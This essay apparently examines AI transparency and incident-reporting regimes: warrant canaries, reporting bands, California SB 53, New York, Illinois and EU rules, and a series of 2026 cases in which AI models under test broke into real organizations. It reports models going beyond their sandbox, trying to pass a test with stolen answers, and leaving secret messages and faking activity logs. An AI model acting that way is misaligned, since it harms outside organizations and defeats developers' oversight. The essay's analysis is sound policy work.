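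The counter-argument seems right that withdrawing a canary is a planned message, since readers can interpret the withdrawal only because of features the company set up beforehand, such as the schedule and the advance notice. To look innocent, a company would need a canary so vague that its disappearance might be an accident, and then the disappearance would inform nobody. The companies' better argument is that the government can prevent this disclosure only by forcing them to lie, and preventing it may not justify that.

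That argument has lost some force since 2014. Wexler expected courts to apply strict scrutiny to forced canaries but perhaps not to ordinary gag orders, which would have given companies with canaries extra protection. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has since applied strict scrutiny to gag orders and upheld them. Both would now face the same test, though a judge could still find a forced lie harder to justify than forced silence.

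Australia bans warrant canaries for one type of warrant. Its 2015 data retention law created the "journalist information warrant", which lets agencies search a journalist's phone and internet records for a source. The law makes it a crime, punishable by two years in prison, to disclose the existence or non-existence of such a warrant. A newspaper therefore can't lawfully say that it knows of none, so it has no statement it could withdraw to signal that one has been issued.

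### Ranges that start at zero

The United States reached a similar result by letting companies publish their totals of national security requests in wide bands. Until 2014, it treated every company's total as classified. It changed this policy after Edward Snowden's leaks, and Congress wrote a version of the new scheme into law in 2015. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* now gives companies under a gag order four formats for reporting their totals.

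| Frequency | Lowest band | What the company counts | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | 0–999 | Each main type of request separately | Last 180 days for FBI letters, an earlier 180 days for surveillance orders |
| Twice a year | 0–499 | Each main type separately | As above |
| Twice a year | 0–249 | All requests together | Last 180 days |
| Once a year | 0–99 | All requests together | A year that ended at least a year before |

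Every lowest band includes zero, so a company that received 1 or 99 requests can publish the same figure as one that received none. The official answer "we can neither confirm nor deny" works the same way, because it is useful only if officials also give it when they have nothing to hide.

Twitter sued in October 2014 for the right to publish more exact figures. It wanted to report its actual totals for the second half of 2013, including "zero" where true, or bands starting at 1, such as 1–24. The FBI refused, but suggested Twitter could say that only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of its users were affected.

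The litigation lasted more than nine years. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), the Ninth Circuit accepted that Twitter had a free speech interest but found the restriction narrow enough, relying mainly on classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers never saw. The FBI said publicly that exact figures would show hostile governments and terrorists which services the United States was watching and which were safe to use. By that reasoning, reporting zero is as sensitive as reporting a large number. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on January 8, 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*, so the ruling stands.

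The ruling does not cover every canary. Twitter had asked for approval before publishing, so the judges did not have to decide whether the government could force a company to keep a false statement online. The government had also conceded in its 2015 brief that a company may say it has never received a national security request, if that is true and it is under no other secrecy obligation. The brief cited rsync.net's canary as an example. The law firm ZwillGen had already argued that no authority could prohibit an accurate canary. Other lawyers were less sure, and Techdirt (2016) reports that as late as 2016 a group of companies told the court it was unclear whether they could say they had received no requests.

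The concession makes narrow canaries less reliable. In the government's view, a company that has received one kind of request may no longer say that it has not received another. A company that publishes "no Section 215 orders" and then receives an FBI letter would have to take the statement down while it is still true, and readers would wrongly infer that it had received a Section 215 order. A narrow canary is more informative than a broad one only if the company can keep it up until the specific event it covers occurs.

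The concession also makes the bands more revealing than they look. If companies with nothing to report can say "none", a reader may wonder why any company would publish "0–99" instead. This is unraveling again, and its strength depends on how many companies with nothing to report use a band anyway, out of caution or to avoid ever having to withdraw a statement. Suppose that 30 of 100 companies have received a request and all 30 use a band. If the other 70 all say "none", a band proves that a company has received a request. If 20 of the 70 use a band, 30 of the 50 companies with bands have received a request, or 60%. If all 70 use a band, the share is 30%, the same as for all companies, so the reader learns nothing from the band.

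### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic's report for the first half of 2025 uses both exact counts and ranges. It lists zero ordinary government requests for user data in all three categories. For national security requests, which Anthropic reports once a year after a one-year delay, it gives a range of "0–99" for 2024, the same range the previous report gave for 2023. Because that range includes zero, the reports would look the same even if Anthropic had received its first national security request in 2024.

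Ordinary requests have since become more common. Anthropic's report for the second half of 2025 lists 2 requests for the content of users' conversations and 20 for other account data. OpenAI's report for the same months lists 75 content requests and 224 for other data, and gives the number of national security requests as "0–249". OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 content requests and 620 others for the first half of 2026.

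None of these reports on government requests contains a canary. Neither company's band reveals whether it has received a national security request, and how strongly a reader should suspect one depends on how the company has reported in the past. If a company adopted the band as a fixed policy from the start, before it had any request to conceal, its use of the band reveals nothing. Pinterest's switch to a band was revealing because it had earlier reported zero.

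There also appears to be no published proposal for AI developers to adopt a canary about their models, although an obscure one could easily exist. The possibilities below are therefore extrapolations from the record of other companies.

### "No secret order about our models"

The closest match to a warrant canary's original purpose would be a statement that the developer has received no government order about its models that it is forbidden to disclose. Governments have begun to issue orders about models, though not secretly. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Senator Warner's office (2026), the department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which officials later described as a narrow finding about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Two weeks later,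 OpenAI said it was limiting the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, as Teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports.

A canary would have added nothing in either case. Bernama reports that Anthropic had to cut off all its users at short notice and told them why, and OpenAI openly explained its delay. A canary would matter for an order whose effects users can't see, such as an instruction to give an agency a private copy of a model or to keep quiet about a flaw in one.

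A warrant canary for AI would most likely cover agencies' early access to models. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. The British defense think tank RUSI describes the access as nominally voluntary and notes in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that a classified threshold determines which models it covers. A developer could state that no agency has had early access to its models on terms the developer can't disclose. Officials might object that such a statement would help outsiders work out the threshold, much as the FBI objected to Twitter reporting zeros.

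A developer would have to publish its first canary before it received a secret order about its models. Afterward, it couldn't truthfully make the statement, and its silence would send no signal because it had never published one. For developers that have already received national security letters about their users, a canary is also legally uncertain. The government's "even by implication" argument concerned types of surveillance request, and nobody has tested whether it would extend to a statement about orders of a completely different kind. A new developer that has received no letters could start now with little legal risk.

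A developer has more room to negotiate when the secrecy comes from a contract. A developer that agrees to give an agency early access can ask for a clause that allows it to withdraw a public statement. If the agency refuses, the developer at least knows before signing that it may not be free to withdraw the statement.

Wexler also describes a technical version, "disclosure by design", in which a company builds a system that automatically reveals intrusions. One example is a tripwire that notifies users when anyone opens their data. An outside firm regularly requests data to check that the tripwire still works, so its removal would be noticeable too. An AI developer could similarly publish a digital fingerprint of each model it offers and let an auditor compare it with the model in use. If the model were changed under a secret order, the two would no longer match. Users would still have to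 trust the developer to run the system honestly, as they do with a written canary.

### "No unreported incident" and "no hidden model"

A developer could also state that it knows of no critical safety incident that it has failed to report. This canary works badly because the developer itself wants to keep the incident secret. Suppose that Cedar, which concealed an incident in the earlier example, had been publishing this statement every quarter. If Cedar withdraws the statement, outsiders will infer an incident and, without details, may imagine a worse one than occurred. Cedar would do better to publish the facts, and if it is determined to hide them, it will keep publishing the statement. Either way, it has no reason to withdraw the statement, which is the only action that would make the canary informative.

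A company under a gag order gains little by deceiving its users about an order it never wanted, and withdrawing its warrant canary is the closest it can come to telling them. The canary relies on the company's willingness to disclose, so it does not make a company honest about something it wants to hide.

Some companies would stay silent about an incident but not lie, perhaps because their lawyers fear liability for a false statement. A canary could expose these companies if they had to keep publishing it. While it is voluntary, they can decline to start, or drop the statement in a redesign like Apple's. Making it compulsory would prevent both, but the canary would then be an ordinary nil report and need the same checks for false reports.

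Another problem with a promise to have "no undisclosed internal model above a certain capability" is that it would be false during the weeks of internal use before each release. The developer would have to withdraw the statement for every new model and restore it at launch, so readers would learn little beyond the development schedule. If the threshold were high enough to make withdrawals rare, a withdrawal would reveal a breakthrough to competitors, and the developer would probably abandon the canary before that happened.

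Canaries are more useful to outside evaluators than to developers in these cases. An evaluator such as METR, whose terms let companies withdraw from its review silently, is under a gag imposed by someone else and may well want readers to know about a withdrawal. It could negotiate the right to print "No company has withdrawn from this exercise" in each edition and omit the sentence once it was no longer true. It would not have to name the company that withdrew.

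Somebody has to notice when a statement goes missing. Reddit's readers did, but EFF warns that people who aren't watching a particular canary may never learn that it changed. Canary Watch had to follow almost 70 publishers with almost as many formats. Frontier AI developers are few enough for one nonprofit or journalist to check every statement on its due date and ask about any that is late. If the developers agreed on one sentence and one date each quarter, a single person could check them all in an afternoon and call about a careless lapse before rumors started.

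## What silence means under the AI reporting laws

By December 2026, three US states and the European Union had passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. All rely on event-triggered reports, and none requires a nil report. A developer that has had a year without serious incidents files nothing, and so does one that is hiding an incident.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on January 1, 2027. The core requirements of Illinois's SB 315 begin on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU AI Act has required incident reports from makers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice details how to meet the EU duty.

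| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident, in four categories | The same four | The same four | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is at risk | "Without undue delay"; the Code allows 2 to 15 days |
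| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Public access | None, except an anonymized yearly summary from January 2027 | None, except a yearly summary from January 2028 | None, except a yearly summary by January 2029 | Confidential, with no yearly summary required |
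| Register | None | Published list of large developers that have filed a statement | Published list of large developers that have filed a statement | Published list of the models covered |
| Nil report | No | No | No | No |
| Redactions in published documents | Allowed, with a description and reason | Allowed, with a description and reason | Allowed, with a description and reason | Developers may publish summaries without sensitive material |
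| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Who reports, and to whom

Under SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York and Illinois use the same threshold. All frontier developers must report incidents, but the states can fine a developer for not reporting only if it is "large", meaning its revenue was above $500 million in the previous year. A company with less revenue that trained such a model on investors' money and then hid an incident would break the law without risking a fine under it.

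In California, the 15 days start when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. Under New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Illinois uses the reasonable-belief test alone. That test makes it harder for a developer to postpone a report by leaving its investigation unfinished. In all three states, though, a developer has no duty to report an incident that nobody at the company noticed.

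A developer may report an incident promptly and still leave the state agency with no record of it. If an incident threatens someone's life, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. California's 15-day duty is "subject to" this rule, so it is unclear whether the developer must also report to the Office of Emergency Services. The office may also let developers comply by following an equivalent federal rule, even if that rule doesn't require them to send California any reports. New York closed this gap by requiring developers to send the state a copy. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and outsiders may never see that contract.

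New York and Illinois will publish lists of large frontier developers. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires these developers to file a statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, which can fine them $1,000 a day for not filing. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. Both states' lists will name only companies that have filed. Outsiders would notice if a famous developer were missing, but they might not be able to tell whether an obscure one had broken the rule or fell below the thresholds, because private companies often don't disclose their revenue or computing use.

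No one can tell from a list of developers that an incident report is missing, because incident reports have no due date, but such a list can be used to find other missing documents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year and to publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Anyone with the state's list can count the missing audits, much as the Oxford group counted missing trial results.

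The Illinois audit covers the developer's published safety framework, which must describe, among other things, how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An auditor should therefore notice if a company barely looks for them. But the audit does not cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a separate section of the law, so auditors are not expressly required to search for incidents that a company found and did not report.

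New York could add a nil report without a new law. New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) allows the office to consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services a much narrower power, to decide which federal rules count as equivalent.

All three states also use a form of marked withholding. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and must keep the original for five years. New York's version is in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. The rule covers safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models, but not incident reports. The state offices must leave out of their yearly summaries anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity,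 public safety or national security, but the laws don't require them to mark the omissions.

The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million line, and a much smaller share for the leading ones. New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) raises the limit to $3 million for repeat violations, as does the Illinois law. In the EU, a company with €10 billion in turnover could owe €300 million. California's fine is far below the size that would make silence reassuring in Marinovic and Varas's model. Lawsuits and lost customers may deter developers more, but those threats existed before the law.

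### Europe's wider trigger

The EU's duty covers more models and more incidents. The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, is capable enough for the duty to apply. Article 3 counts the death of a single person as a serious incident, along with serious damage to health, property or the environment. Under the Code of Practice, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must then update an unresolved report at least every four weeks.

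The five-day category includes the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. In the three US states, such a theft is reportable in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. But the Code binds only the companies that sign it, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. A company outside the Code still has to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it has more room to argue about what counts as a serious incident and how long it may take to report one.

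Europe can also investigate a silent developer more easily, because the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and evaluate models, while SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable power. But outsiders in Europe learn even less than those in California, because the reports are confidential and the Act does not require a yearly count. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) lets the Commission share information with other governments under confidentiality agreements, so US officials could learn from the Commission about an incident at an American company that no American law required it to report.

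### A real intrusion and four legal categories

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same four ways, and New York's wording is in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*. Three of the categories require actual harm:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The laws define such a risk by its scale, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage from one incident.
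- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.

The remaining category, deception, applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during evaluations designed to elicit it.

A spy who quietly copied a company's best model would therefore probably trigger no report. California's legislators had considered a broader definition. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, lists amendments made to answer opponents, including one that limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. The law's whistleblower chapter still has a wider definition, which also covers the theft of model weights if it results in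 damage to or loss of property.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intrusion injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined each element of that category.

Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, because they got around its restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. The models may instead have been using every available means to solve the task, and in July the public record did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena also thought the exclusion for evaluations arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability on a set task and had not planned for an attack on a real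 company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion more broadly, as covering safety evaluations like OpenAI's. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better, since the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deception itself.

They considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to prove. Most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible consequences of its actions, and this intrusion was a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. But there is a reasonable argument that the intrusion met this element, because the laws' definition of catastrophic risk specifically names cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The OpenAI models did both, though on a small scale. The laws do not settle whether a small example of the named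 conduct demonstrates a greater risk of a large one.

Later evidence strengthened the case for deception. According to Mission Local, an independent report from late August found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That is much closer to deceiving a developer's monitoring than anything Arnold and Llerena could have known about in July.

### "Did not meet the threshold"

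Two California Assembly committees questioned developers and state officials on August 10, 2026, more than seven months after SB 53 took effect. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53" (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

Bauer-Kahan, a legislator who oversees the law, publicly asked Jonathan Snow whether the reporting portal had received any reports. Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services who is responsible for the portal, said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He did not give a number, and his answer did not make clear whether the portal had received any reports.

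Snow did not explain which part of the definition the incident failed to meet. Earlier in the same hearing, OpenAI's representative, John Lindsay, had declined to give the incident a legal classification because the company was still investigating. The state therefore took a position before OpenAI had finished its investigation, and more than two weeks before outside investigators reported the faked logs. The office has no duty to announce any change in its position since then.

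A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That does not explain why this incident fell outside the law. Unlike WTO members, Californians have no right to demand an explanation, and even if a developer had filed a report, the records exemption would keep them from seeing it.

Snow also told legislators that the public knew about the summer's incidents through voluntary disclosure, and that the state had briefed developers on their SB 53 duties only afterward. Before those briefings, a developer might have stayed silent because it misunderstood the law. A developer might also stay silent because it does not know about an incident. Anthropic's Kyla Guru said that after OpenAI's disclosure, her company searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases, previously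 unknown to it, in which its models had gotten into the systems of real organizations.

Guru said that one of the models in the Anthropic cases was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving less capable models but does not require it. She suggested that legislators consider whether the computing threshold is still right. The law provides for a yearly review of the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", in which reviewers should aim for definitions that outsiders can verify. The review does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident", which was the obstacle in the OpenAI case.

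The summer also showed that a company's silence was weak evidence that it had had no incidents. In July, KQED listed Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI among the developers that had revealed no similar events, and warned that this did not mean none had happened. By August 10, Snow was saying that AI systems from Meta, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, had gained unauthorized access to other businesses.

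### What a count of zero would tell a reader

California has not published its first yearly summary of incidents, which is not due until January 1, 2027. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's tracker of agency reports, lists that date and further due dates every year until 2038. Anyone can therefore see if the Office of Emergency Services misses a deadline, but SB 53 created no such tracker for developers.

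The summary could easily report zero incidents. At least six intrusions by AI models became public in 2026, two involving OpenAI, three involving Anthropic and one or more involving Meta. According to Mission Local, the second OpenAI case emerged when Reuters linked the company to agents that had hijacked a German website in May. If the office treats the others as it treated the Hugging Face intrusion, none of them will count.

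A zero would rule out very little. It would mean that the office had reviewed no report of a model killing or injuring someone, but the public would probably know about a mass-casualty event anyway. Arnold and Llerena make the same point about the law as a whole. A zero would be most informative about deception, which can happen entirely inside a developer's computers. Even there, it would mean only that no developer had both concluded that a case met every part of the definition and reported it to the state.

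To estimate the effect of such a narrow definition, suppose a reader thinks frontier developers together have either 10 or 20 serious incidents a year, and considers the two equally likely. As in the earlier example, staff notice four in five incidents, and developers report nine in ten of those that meet the definition.

| Share of incidents that meet the definition | Chance of zero reports if there were 10 incidents | Chance of zero reports if there were 20 incidents | Reader's belief in 10 after seeing a zero |
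|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 87% | 52% |
| 10% | 49% | 24% | 67% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.07% | 97% |

The zero moves the reader's belief from 50% to 52% if the definition catches one incident in a hundred, and to 97% if it catches half. But the reader should also be suspicious of a zero under the broader definition, because the chance that even 10 incidents would produce no reports is less than 3%. As with polio surveillance, an unexpectedly empty record would suggest that developers were not looking or not filing, whereas an empty record is normal under the narrow definition.

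A number above zero would also be hard to interpret. The summary covers incidents that the office has reviewed, and the office may review reports from the public as well as from developers. Unless the summary separates the two, a count of three could mean that developers reported all three incidents or none of them. Incidents that developers reported only to the police or a federal agency might not appear.

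From January 2027, California's attorney general must also publish an anonymized summary of reports from employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. The law protects these employees if they disclose a violation, including a failure to report an incident. If the office counted no incidents but the attorney general counted several employee reports, readers would have reason to doubt the office's count. The comparison would be imperfect because employees can also report other dangers and violations, and the summary may not separate them. Late amendments to the bill also removed contractors from the protections.

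Scott Singer and colleagues are more hopeful about the law as a whole in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53. They describe SB 53 as a first step that trusts developers to disclose evidence and government bodies to verify it. They also say California will need to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. Such verification will be difficult for incidents, because an official has to know that an incident occurred before checking what a company said about it.

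### Summaries of "any" assessment

SB 53 contains one duty that resembles periodic reporting. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The quarterly deadline should make a missing summary easy to notice.

The word "any" weakens the duty, because a developer that made no assessment during the quarter can argue that it owes no summary. The law does not require it to file a statement that it made none. The developer may also choose another "reasonable schedule" and tell the office in writing, though New York's office, unlike California's, has to agree to the change. When a quarter passes without a summary, the office may be able to tell whether one was due under the schedule, but not whether the developer assessed its risks and kept the result to itself.

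SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and to comply with that framework. If the developer promises an assessment every quarter, skipping one is a violation. But the developer writes the framework and can promise less. If it promises only to assess its models "as appropriate," a violation would be hard to identify.

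Arnold and Llerena warn that when a duty to report depends on an assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have an incentive to skip them or do them less rigorously. Polinsky and Shavell found the same problem with disclosure duties in general. The effect should be weaker here because the summaries are confidential, so a developer does not lose customers over an unfavorable one. An unfavorable summary could still attract officials' attention, and a developer that expected this might prefer not to have a written assessment.

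Outsiders can't check any of this. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page for the state's reporting portal, allows both incident reports and the periodic summaries to be submitted confidentially. At the August hearing, Snow said his office "can receive" the summaries but did not say whether it had received any. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish risk assessments of models they used internally, but the late amendments moved these assessments into the confidential channel.

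The states also differ on who else in government may see the summaries. New York's office may choose to pass them to other government bodies. California expressly lets officials share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but does not list the internal-use summaries among the documents they may share. It also limits access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. A legislator may therefore be no more able than a journalist to find out whether developers are filing them.

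### A breach that outsiders could allege

The published parts of SB 53 work very differently. A large frontier developer must post its safety framework online, follow it, and publish a report with summaries of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. In February 2026, about a week after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, used these documents to accuse the company of a specific violation.

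*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had classified the model as its first with "high" cybersecurity risk. According to the Midas Project, the company's framework required special safeguards for such models, to protect against an AI that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

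OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. In its view, the framework required the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on tests and the judgment of its own experts. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

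Neither side has a conclusive case on this record. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests, so the Midas Project could reasonably question the result. But a company that misreads its own ambiguous sentence is in a different position from one that ignores a clear promise, and SB 53 excuses reasonable, good-faith statements about compliance. The timing of the clarification is awkward for OpenAI. If the clarification changed the framework, the law required OpenAI to publish the modified version and a justification within 30 days, but no such duty arose if it only explained what the framework had always meant.

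The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, so outsiders can't tell whether the state rejected the complaint, pursued it quietly or never examined it. But Mission Local reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation after the Hugging Face intrusion.

Even without an official answer, the Midas Project got much further than anyone could with a missing incident report. It could quote the rule, identify the model and the date, and compare the company's promise with the company's own account of its actions. OpenAI had to respond on the substance, and other experts could read the same documents and take sides. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, for example, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

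The release report is also event-triggered, but a missing one is visible because the public can see the release of a new model and knows that a report must accompany it. Cedar's incident happened out of sight, so nobody outside the company knew that a report was due. For events the public can see, an event-triggered duty can work well without a fixed schedule or nil reports, provided the developer has to publish. SB 53 requires a release report only when the developer makes a model available to others, and excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation, so the duty does not cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

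A European watchdog would find such a complaint harder to make. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act requires disclosure to regulators, whereas California requires publication. Under the Code, developers send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office and publish only summaries, and only when needed to assess or reduce risks. European officials can compare a developer's promises with its conduct in more detail than Californians can, but outsiders must rely on those officials to do so.

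SB 53's ban on false statements could also give some legal force to a voluntary nil report. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. If Alder stated publicly that it had found no critical safety incidents during the year, customers would have some reason to believe it, because a knowingly false statement would probably be illegal. Cedar could avoid that legal risk by publishing nothing, and under current law its silence would look the same as that of an honest developer that had not thought to make a statement.

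## What AI developers disclosed and left unsaid in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, AI models under test got into the systems of real organizations. No law required developers to tell the public about these incidents, but at least eight disclosures came out. These disclosures provide some evidence of what developers reveal voluntarily and what causes the rest to become public.

### Eight disclosures

On July 16, Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI agent seemed to have broken into its systems, and said it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as its own on July 21. Harmonious Discourse's *The Courtesy Regime* (2026), an essay on that summer's disclosures, stresses that the victim found the breach, contained it and published before the company responsible came forward.

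Anthropic began searching its own test logs on July 23, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and by the next day had identified all three intrusions, the earliest from April. On July 27 the company told the affected organizations and the firm that had built the tests, and on July 30 it told the public.

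The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its own case on August 4. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of one hacking test. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by an Anthropic model and 2 by an OpenAI model. The same day, OpenAI (2026) described its part in that case and a separate break-in during a test run by an outside firm.

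Later disclosures depended more on journalists. Meta confirmed a similar incident on August 6, after The Information reported it, and promised a full retrospective, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In September, reporters revealed an older case at OpenAI and one at Google. Anthropic (2026) later disclosed a fourth case of its own, from January.

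| Whose model | When it happened | When the public learned | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | July 9–13 | July 16; OpenAI identified on July 21 | The victim |
| Anthropic (three organizations) | From April | July 30 | Anthropic's own search |
| Anthropic and OpenAI (UK test) | July 25–28 | August 4 | The evaluator's monitoring |
| OpenAI (outside test) | Not stated | August 4 | The testing firm told OpenAI |
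| Meta (outside test) | Not stated | August 6 | Journalists |
| OpenAI (German wiki) | From May | September 4 | Outside researchers and journalists |
| Google (three companies) | May | September 19 | Journalists |
| Anthropic (fourth case) | January | After August 31 | Anthropic's preparations for an outside review |

### Did one disclosure force the next?

The cases came out in nearly the reverse of the order expected under unraveling, in which the developers with the best records disclose first. The attack on Hugging Face, among the most serious cases, came out first because the victim noticed it. Google's three cases were among the last to come out, although Google says its model stopped in all of them, which should have made them easy to disclose early.

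Sabin (2026) points out in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google was by then one of the few leading developers that had not disclosed a security lapse. If staying silent had begun to hurt developers, the harm should have been near its peak at that point. Yet Google disclosed nothing until the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026).

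A shared vendor explains more of the sequence. Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, ran the tests behind all of Anthropic's own cases, the Meta and Google cases, and one of OpenAI's. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on July 27. On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case, and also about related incidents at other developers. The Meta story appeared eight days later. These dates don't prove that one message caused the next, but once a vendor knows about incidents at several clients, each client has to expect that another client may reveal the news. In Marinovic and Varas's model, this is a rise in μ, the rate at which outsiders discover bad news.

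Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted its own search. It learned from OpenAI's case what to look for, so this is not unraveling either, because Anthropic had not been withholding bad news that became too damaging to hide. Anthropic's post then encouraged other developers to do similar reviews, which gave any that had used the same vendor a weaker excuse for not knowing.

There is little evidence that outsiders punished silence. On August 10, after Meta had confirmed its incident, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that many experts were questioning the practices of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two firms that had disclosed the most. Harmonious Discourse argues that disclosure hurt both companies' reputations, while the other developer in the UK test escaped criticism because nobody knew its name. That example is wrong because AISI's report had named the developer, Anthropic.

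Companies that journalists exposed faced criticism for delaying disclosure. TechSpot wrote in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) that Google "kept it quiet for months". But such criticism deters a company from staying silent only if it expects the incident to be discovered. Nobody has measured whether customers left any of these developers because of an incident or the silence about it.

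### When nobody had noticed

By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the intrusions. Anthropic and Irregular, the testing firm, had not known about them either, so none of the four had been silent in order to hide them.

Hugging Face's security team caught the intruder, and the company was willing to publicize the breach. Many organizations have neither such a team nor that willingness, so a developer can't rely on victims to tell it what its models have done. The testers also lacked purpose-built alarms. AISI discovered its incident because its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It is now auditing past evaluations for similar behavior it may have missed.

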